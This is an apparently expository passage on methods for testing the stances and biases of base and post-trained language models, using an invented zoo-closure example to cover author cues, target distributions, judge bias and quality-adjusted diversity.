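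Yao and colleagues looked at factual questions, using thirteen checkpoints from five families of models. They inserted one sentence before a multiple-choice question, for instance one in which a professor says that the answer is B, and measured how much the probabilities moved. For a model that has the right answer, the lead of that answer over the suggested one is

$$\text{gap} = \log P(\text{own answer}) - \log P(\text{suggested answer})$$

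and the push is the amount by which the sentence reduces the gap. If the gap is 2, the model's own answer is about seven times as probable as the suggestion. A push of 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, while the same push would overturn an answer with a gap of 1. Counting only changed answers therefore mixes up how strongly a sentence influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. The same applies to a leaning: if an author cue fails to change the verdict, the cue may be weak or the leaning strong.

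Every base model gave more weight to a claim in the prompt when its source was more credible, and ranked the sources in the same order as the post-trained models did. A professor's claim shifted the answer more than a claim from someone who is usually wrong about such things. Both claims named the same answer letter, so copying the letter can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that base models respond to who is speaking as well as to what they say, though the questions were factual, and "professor" may just be a word that tends to appear near correct answers. In conversation, base models largely kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, whereas post-trained models changed theirs more often. Studies that test claims in the prompt and studies that test objections can therefore reach opposite conclusions about base models.

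### Varying authors and questions separately

Yao and colleagues varied the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A test for essays can use the same design, with a byline as the author cue and several related disputes as the questions. Coders score each completion 1 if it argues against keeping the animals, −1 if it argues for keeping them and 0 if it reaches no conclusion. The average stance for author $a$ on question $q$ then splits into four parts:

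$$\bar s_{aq} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_q + \gamma_{aq}$$

The overall average is $\mu$, and $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_q$ are the amounts that the author and the question add to it. What remains, $\gamma_{aq}$, is specific to the pairing, as when zookeepers defend zoos but not pony rides. With $Q$ questions, the share of the variation that authors explain is

$$\frac{Q\sum_a \alpha_a^2}{\sum_{a,q}(\bar s_{aq}-\mu)^2}$$

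Here are invented results for two models:

| Byline | Model 1: zoo | Aquarium | Ponies | Model 2: zoo | Aquarium | Ponies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-shelter volunteer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Retired zookeeper | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

For model 1, authors explain 1.5/1.6, or 94%, of the variation, and questions explain most of the rest. The stance switches sides with the byline, as the simulated-author account predicts. For model 2, authors explain 0.06/0.075, or 80%, but the stance barely varies. Even when the byline is a retired zookeeper, the model argues for closing the zoo. Its leaning shows in the overall average of 0.70, which the calculation subtracts before making any comparisons. The percentages are therefore useful only alongside the average and the size of the differences.

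Each combination also needs several wordings. If one wording of the zookeeper's zoo prompt averages 0.8 and another −0.6, the local-pattern account becomes much more plausible. With 300 completions in a cell, the standard error of its average can be nearly 0.06, so the differences of 0.05 between neighbouring cells in model 2 could easily be noise. Three bylines are also too few to represent authors in general. The tester would learn more from twelve bylines, twelve questions and three wordings, with ten completions per prompt (4,320 in total), than from thousands of completions of nine cells.

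Another control helps show whether the model is inferring an author or just responding to a word. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it. The equivalent here is a line such as "Also in this issue: an interview with an animal-shelter volunteer", placed above an article with no byline. If this line shifts the article's stance as much as the volunteer's byline does, the words are probably responsible, and the model need not have inferred anything about the writer.

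Model 2's zookeepers look like evidence of the model's own leaning, but a model that imitates people badly could also produce surprising zookeepers. Comparing the completions with articles by real people in the same occupations can help. If $h_{aq}$ is the real writers' average stance and $m_{aq}$ the model's, the tester can fit a line:

$$m_{aq} = k + b\,h_{aq}$$

Poor imitation pulls the scores for every kind of author towards the middle, which lowers the slope $b$. A leaning shifts all the scores towards one side, which changes $k$. Suppose real volunteers average 0.8 and real zookeepers −0.8. A model that scores 0.4 and −0.4 has a slope of 0.5 and a $k$ of 0, so it imitates weakly but has no leaning. A model that scores 0.9 and −0.3 has a slope of 0.75 and a $k$ of 0.3, which is a leaning towards closing.

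The real writers used for comparison have to resemble those in the training text. If the zookeepers who write online are mostly critics of zoos, a model that writes critical zookeepers is imitating them correctly. Comparing its zookeepers with those in a trade journal would then make the model appear to have a leaning it doesn't have.

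## Judging completions when the prompt leaves the conclusion open

A judge biased toward closing the zoo may give high marks to every essay for closing it and low marks to every essay for keeping it open. The average mark then depends on how often the model took the judge's side, not on how well it argued. Both human and model judges can have this bias.

An open prompt fits both conclusions, so there is no answer key that could correct the marks. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish correct answers, which people can verify or almost everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or the support of a large part of the population. Closing the zoo and keeping it are both reasonable. Hard legal questions raise the same problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that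 researchers can check whether an argument leads a decision-maker to the right answer on an easy question, but that a hard question has no established answer. The tester therefore has to judge something other than the conclusion.

### Three standards

Faithfulness is how plausible a text is as a continuation of its opening, given the genre and the implied author. Argument quality depends on whether the reasons support the conclusion, the facts are right and the text meets objections. Warrant is whether the text is only as confident as its grounds allow. Here are three invented completions of the open zoo prompt with the forum line above it:

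> close it. been saying so for years. my cousin worked there one summer and says the lynx just stare at the wall. anyone who disagrees has never been

> The zoo should close. A wild lynx hunts over many square miles, and no city can offer it a hundredth of that. The money would also protect more lynx in the wild. Some say the zoo teaches children about animals, but a lynx asleep behind glass teaches them very little. No honest council member could vote to keep it.

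> We can't tell from the lynx enclosure's location whether the zoo should close. I'd want to see the accounts and a vet's report first.

The post about the cousin is very faithful, but its reasons are hearsay and an insult. The essay on wild lynx is fairly well argued, but it sounds more like an editorial than a forum post, and its last sentence is far more certain than its reasons justify. The request for the accounts is as cautious as the evidence requires, but it contains no argument about the zoo's future.

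The right standard depends on the question. Faithfulness is the fairest test of a base model as a predictor. Argument quality is the relevant standard for studying what kinds of reasoning pretraining can produce. Warrant matters most when a reader might act on the text.

The tester should report the three scores separately, because a total can hide which scores raised it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean scored six student essays and 24 model-written ones on a 100-point rubric. The model-written essays had higher totals, mainly because of organisation and formal features. But the student essays had the best or joint-best averages for creativity and natural phrasing, although the raters agreed only weakly on those criteria.

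Judges should also score warrant one text at a time. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) gave a model judge short factual answers in assertive and hedged versions. When the judge scored each answer alone, it was 99.8% accurate and treated the two styles almost identically. When it had to choose between two equally correct answers, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. If essays produce a similar effect, comparing them in pairs would favor overconfident ones.

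Hedging can also earn undeserved credit. The model grader in *ArguAgent* (2026) sometimes counted remarks such as "it depends on the definition" as replies to an opposing view, while human graders saw them only as qualifications. Asking for the zoo's accounts doesn't answer an objection either.

### What a distribution of conclusions should match

These standards apply to one completion at a time, and a completion can meet all of them while taking a side. They don't measure whether a set of completions represents the debate, since a hundred excellent essays could all argue for closing the zoo. An even split between the sides wouldn't make the essays good, either. The tester needs a target to call a distribution good or bad. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that anyone making such a claim has to specify both what the model should do with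 disagreement and whose views define success. They add that a concentrated distribution is appropriate where people largely agree.

The training text is the natural target for a base model, because pretraining rewards the model for matching it. The relevant texts are those that begin like the prompt, not the whole corpus. But people who are content with their zoo may seldom write about it, so even a perfect match would reproduce the views of those who write. A match therefore shows that the model predicts well, but not that it is fair. Developers' choices also change the target. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in pretraining data, and a much larger surplus in the instruction data used to post-train Olmo 3, which had 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

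If completions are meant to stand in for people's opinions, it makes sense to judge them against the opinions of a human population. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 economics questions from a 2019 survey of Americans. Three base models and their post-trained versions answered in free text as interview participants, and a judge model matched each answer to one of four options. The researchers did this for Americans as a whole and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

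The base models' answers differed from the survey's by an average total variation distance of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained models. An even split across the four options would have differed by only 0.27, and the base models did better than that in just 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option, they did better in 20 of 21. The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Some of the errors may reflect changes in opinion, because the survey was several years older than much of the models' training text.

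A model's completions can match the views of a whole population and still be far off for groups within it. To adapt an example from Wu and Bodhwani, suppose the city has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other want the zoo closed. A model that reverses the two groups still produces the right overall figure, 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Comparing completions under different bylines could reveal this error. Sorensen and colleagues also object that someone has to choose the population, that a faithful match reproduces harmful majority views, and that many open-ended questions have no survey data.

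Experts know how much room a lynx needs and what it costs to move one, but whether a city should keep lynx is partly a question of values, and zoo vets might answer it very differently from animal-rights philosophers. Experts are also expensive, and their time is probably better spent checking the essays' factual claims than setting a target for the conclusions.

**An even split** needs no data and favours neither side. The usual objection is that it creates false balance by treating a fringe view and a well-supported one as equals. It also depends on how the tester lists the options. If "move the animals to a larger site" becomes a third possibility, each side's share falls from a half to a third. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead defines a response as neutral if both sides approve of it equally. Fifty angry essays for each side would split evenly, but none of them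 would be neutral in this sense. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is impossible but that a system can be more or less neutral. An even split is therefore more useful as a reference point than as a pass mark.

The choice of target can decide the result. In the running example, 71% of the completions that reach a verdict favour closing the zoo. Here is how far that is from four invented targets:

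| Target | Share for closing | Distance from the completions |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 70% | 0.01 |
| City residents | 45% | 0.26 |
| Experts | 75% | 0.04 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.21 |

The model does well by two of these targets and poorly by the others. With only 85 verdicts, the 95% interval for the share in favour of closing runs from 60% to 79%, so the sample is too small to show whether the model is closer to its training documents or to the experts. The tester should name the target before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that makes the model look good.

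### How to keep the judge's opinion out of the scores

Human judges have the same problem as model judges. According to *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, many studies have found that people rate everyday arguments more highly when they agree with the claim. This happens even with formal logic. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

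The tester should start by blinding the judges, removing anything that shows whether a text came from a base model, a post-trained model or a person. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that both people and model judges trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. University of Zurich researchers reported a related effect for nationality. Several models largely agreed in their judgments of a set of texts, but approved of them much less when the researchers falsely named "a person from China" as the author. A byline in the prompt is harder to deal with because judges need it to assess faithfulness. One group of judges can score faithfulness with the byline, while another scores the argument without it.

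Judges should not see each other's verdicts either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge checked whether a program had moved 200 rows of data correctly. It confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the program a score of 0.99. After reading a false warning from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but gave a score of 0.70 and failed the program. A judge can't verify an essay by counting, so an earlier verdict could easily have more influence.

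The tester then covers the sentences that state the verdict, and the judges note each reason and score how strong it seems. Afterwards they see the verdict and decide whether the reasons support it. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, since a complaint about a cramped enclosure usually reveals the writer's side.

Every judge should also get similar numbers of essays for each conclusion. If a judge reads only essays for closing zoos and gives them all low marks, the scores won't show whether the judge is strict or opposes closing zoos. If the model wrote too few essays for one side, researchers can generate more with the prompts that specify the conclusion.

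Finally, the tester reverses the conclusion while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists use a similar design to measure belief bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test with four pairs of logical arguments. In each pair, logic and common belief point to the same answer in one argument and conflict in the other. A person counts as biased on a pair only if they get the conflicting argument wrong and the other right, which excludes people who are simply bad at logic.

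An essay makes a full argument, which should get worse when its verdict is reversed. A lower score after the reversal is therefore not evidence of bias, but a higher score is.

### Two essays and two judges

Here are two invented completions of the open prompt, which mentions the lynx enclosure inside the main gate. Essay A argues for closing the zoo:

> The zoo should close. A wild lynx hunts over many square miles, and the enclosure by the gate is smaller than a tennis court. The money for next year's roof repairs would pay for a decade of work at the wetland reserve. Supporters point out that the zoo brings visitors downtown, but most of those visitors arrive by school bus and leave before lunch.

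Essay B argues for keeping it:

> The zoo should stay open. Lynx tend to live longer in zoos than in the wild, and these were born here and have never hunted. A ticket costs six dollars, which makes the zoo the only day out many local families can afford. Critics point out that the enclosure is small, but the council has already set aside the money to double it.

Two judges score each criterion from 0 to 4. When scoring factual accuracy, they consider only the general claims about lynx, because nobody can check the details of an invented zoo.

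| Criterion | A, judge 1 | B, judge 1 | A, judge 2 | B, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a plausible continuation? | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do the reasons support the conclusion? | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Are the facts right? | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Does it meet an objection? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Is its confidence justified? | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Judge 1 slightly prefers A, perhaps because doubling a small enclosure still leaves it small. Judge 2 prefers A much more strongly. This looks suspicious, since the essays have almost the same structure, but judge 2 might have noticed a real weakness in B.

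The tester now swaps "should close" and "should stay open" in the first sentence of each essay, and also gives the judges the two verdicts without reasons. The table shows the combined scores for support and objections, out of 8.

| Text | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A as written (for closing) | 5 | 6 |
| B as written (for keeping) | 4 | 1 |
| A with the verdict "should stay open" | 1 | 0 |
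| B with the verdict "should close" | 1 | 4 |
| "The zoo should close." | 0 | 3 |
| "The zoo should stay open." | 0 | 0 |

Judge 1 gives both reversed essays a low score, as a fair judge should. Judge 2 raises B's score from 1 to 4 when the essay's verdict changes, although its arguments now contradict its conclusion. Judge 2 also gives 3 points to a bare statement that the zoo should close. No weakness in B could explain either result, so judge 2 is evidently rewarding the verdict.

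The tester should repeat the check on a few dozen essays from several disputes, because one odd score could be an accident. A biased judge can create a false finding about the model. In the running example, 20 of 60 completions for closing the zoo contained a full argument, compared with 2 of 25 for keeping it. A judge like this one could produce the same figures even if the essays on both sides were equally good.

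### What model judges get wrong

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published equivalent of this check. It asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was from 1 to 7. The bare claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, though neither sentence offers evidence. Human raters gave both sentences 1. All 15 models in the study showed this bias.

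Longer, well-written essays with the same structure also lost points if they reached a harmful conclusion, from 0.24 points with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 3.40 with Gemma 2 9B. Telling the models to ignore whether they agreed didn't solve the problem. In 88% of the high scores for bare claims that the researchers examined, the model had given the score despite identifying the lack of evidence.

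To test whether the judges were just sensibly rating true claims as more persuasive than false ones, the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on documents praising an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. The rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, while the rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Those are among the most extreme cases, and the average shifts were between 1 and 1.7 points. Since there are no facts about Anvik, the training must have caused the shifts. The bias may well be smaller for the future of a zoo, which is a much milder subject than bleach.

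Agreement among judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models with different political leanings, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91). On average, they gave a left-leaning control text 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5, though the balanced text should have scored about 0. A tester can include a few control texts like these to see where a judge's midpoint lies. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) chose judges from China, the EU and the US because a model's own leanings affect how it labels political text. Those three judges also agreed well, though least on the Russia-Ukraine war.

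A model's opinions may affect both the essays it writes and the scores it gives. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), a judge model rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they contradicted the prior beliefs of the model that wrote them. A gap between two sides' scores can therefore come from the writer, the judge or both. The reversed-conclusion check helps identify the judge's part.

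Judges may also favour their own writing. In 2024, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggested that the cause was predictability, since most of the models it tested preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Predictability is probably only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between a judge's preferences and the predictability of answers in different languages, and the judge still favoured English answers over equally predictable ones in other languages. If judges prefer predictable text, base models are at a disadvantage, because their writing is usually more varied than an assistant's.

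Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria would solve the problem. They used tasks in which a program could check the right answer, and calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

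A fair judge would score 1, even if it were lenient with everyone. On instructions such as "no commas", most judges scored between 1.0 and 1.5, and few of the differences from 1 were statistically significant. On programming tasks, GPT-5 scored about 20, but it was right on 97% of those verdicts, so the ratio compares small numbers of mistakes. Judges showed much more self-preference when choosing the better of two answers than when applying yes-or-no criteria. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

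Model judges don't always favor their own writing. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Gemini rated its own texts 0.45 percentage points less even-handed than two other judges did. Avoiding a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the completions is still sensible. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that large post-trained models are more certain about what comes next when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, while the base models it tested showed no difference. No one has tested whether a post-trained judge treats its own base model's writing as familiar.

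The evidence on length is mixed. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's explanation was that it had treated anything over 300 words as strong content. But on one set of essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the models' scores correlated with length about as strongly as human scores did (0.39 and 0.37), and the main difference was in strictness. A tester can calculate the same correlation for each judge.

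Style may be a bigger problem for base models. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two model graders marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. A base model that continues a forum post in the same style would lose marks for argument quality because it matched the prompt's style. The tester could have someone rewrite a few of the posts in formal English without changing the reasons, then see whether the scores change.

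Asking a judge to reason before scoring reduces some of these biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more robust against every bias it tested, including preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer came first. It did not test whether judges favor conclusions they agree with. Zahraei and colleagues did, and found that explicit reasoning made this bias worse in 40% of conditions. Reasoning may help a judge ignore superficial features of a text while also giving it more opportunity to justify its opinions.

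If the tester has to compare essays in pairs, each pair should appear in both orders, because a judge can favor an essay for its position. Shi, Ma and colleagues studied this bias in *Judging the Judges*, with 15 model judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. Scoring essays separately avoids the bias.

### Counting only the good completions

Quality scores can also change a comparison between models, because some of the extra variety in base models' text is nonsense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which gives credit only for outputs that are both good and different in meaning. In its simplest form, for $K$ outputs from one prompt, it is

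$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{K}$$

The researchers used Llama models and post-trained versions of them. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and produced output on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched. The models also wrote stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity.

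When the researchers ignored quality, models trained on preferences were less diverse than base models, by 4.58 standard deviations for stories and 2.29 for code. When they counted quality, the preference-trained models were more diverse, by 1.53 and 1.29. They came out ahead because many more of their programs worked. This doesn't mean that preference training gave them more ideas, since among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than models trained only on examples of instructions and answers.

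The same thing could happen with arguments. Suppose a base model writes 100 completions of the open zoo prompt, of which 20 are full arguments with 12 different main reasons between them. Its post-trained version writes 90 full arguments in 100 completions, with 18 different main reasons. The effective diversity is 0.12 for the base model and 0.18 for the post-trained one, but a reader who took 20 full arguments from each would probably find more variety in the base model's. Someone who wants as many usable arguments as possible from 100 attempts should prefer the post-trained model. Studies of the range of a model's ideas should compare equal numbers of full arguments.

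The study did not test arguments, and its story results depend on a model judge that may have some of the biases described above. The code results avoid that problem, but the version of the diversity measure used for them compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model can therefore raise its diversity score somewhat by failing some of the time.

Filtering by quality can also change the conclusion distribution. If the tester keeps only the 22 full arguments in the running example, 20 of which are for closing, the share for closing rises from 71% to 91% and the entropy falls from 0.87 bits to 0.44. This may be because the model argues better for the side it takes more often. But if judge 2 did the filtering, the judge could have caused much of the change. The tester should report the distribution before and after filtering, and run the reversed-conclusion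 check on whoever does the filtering.
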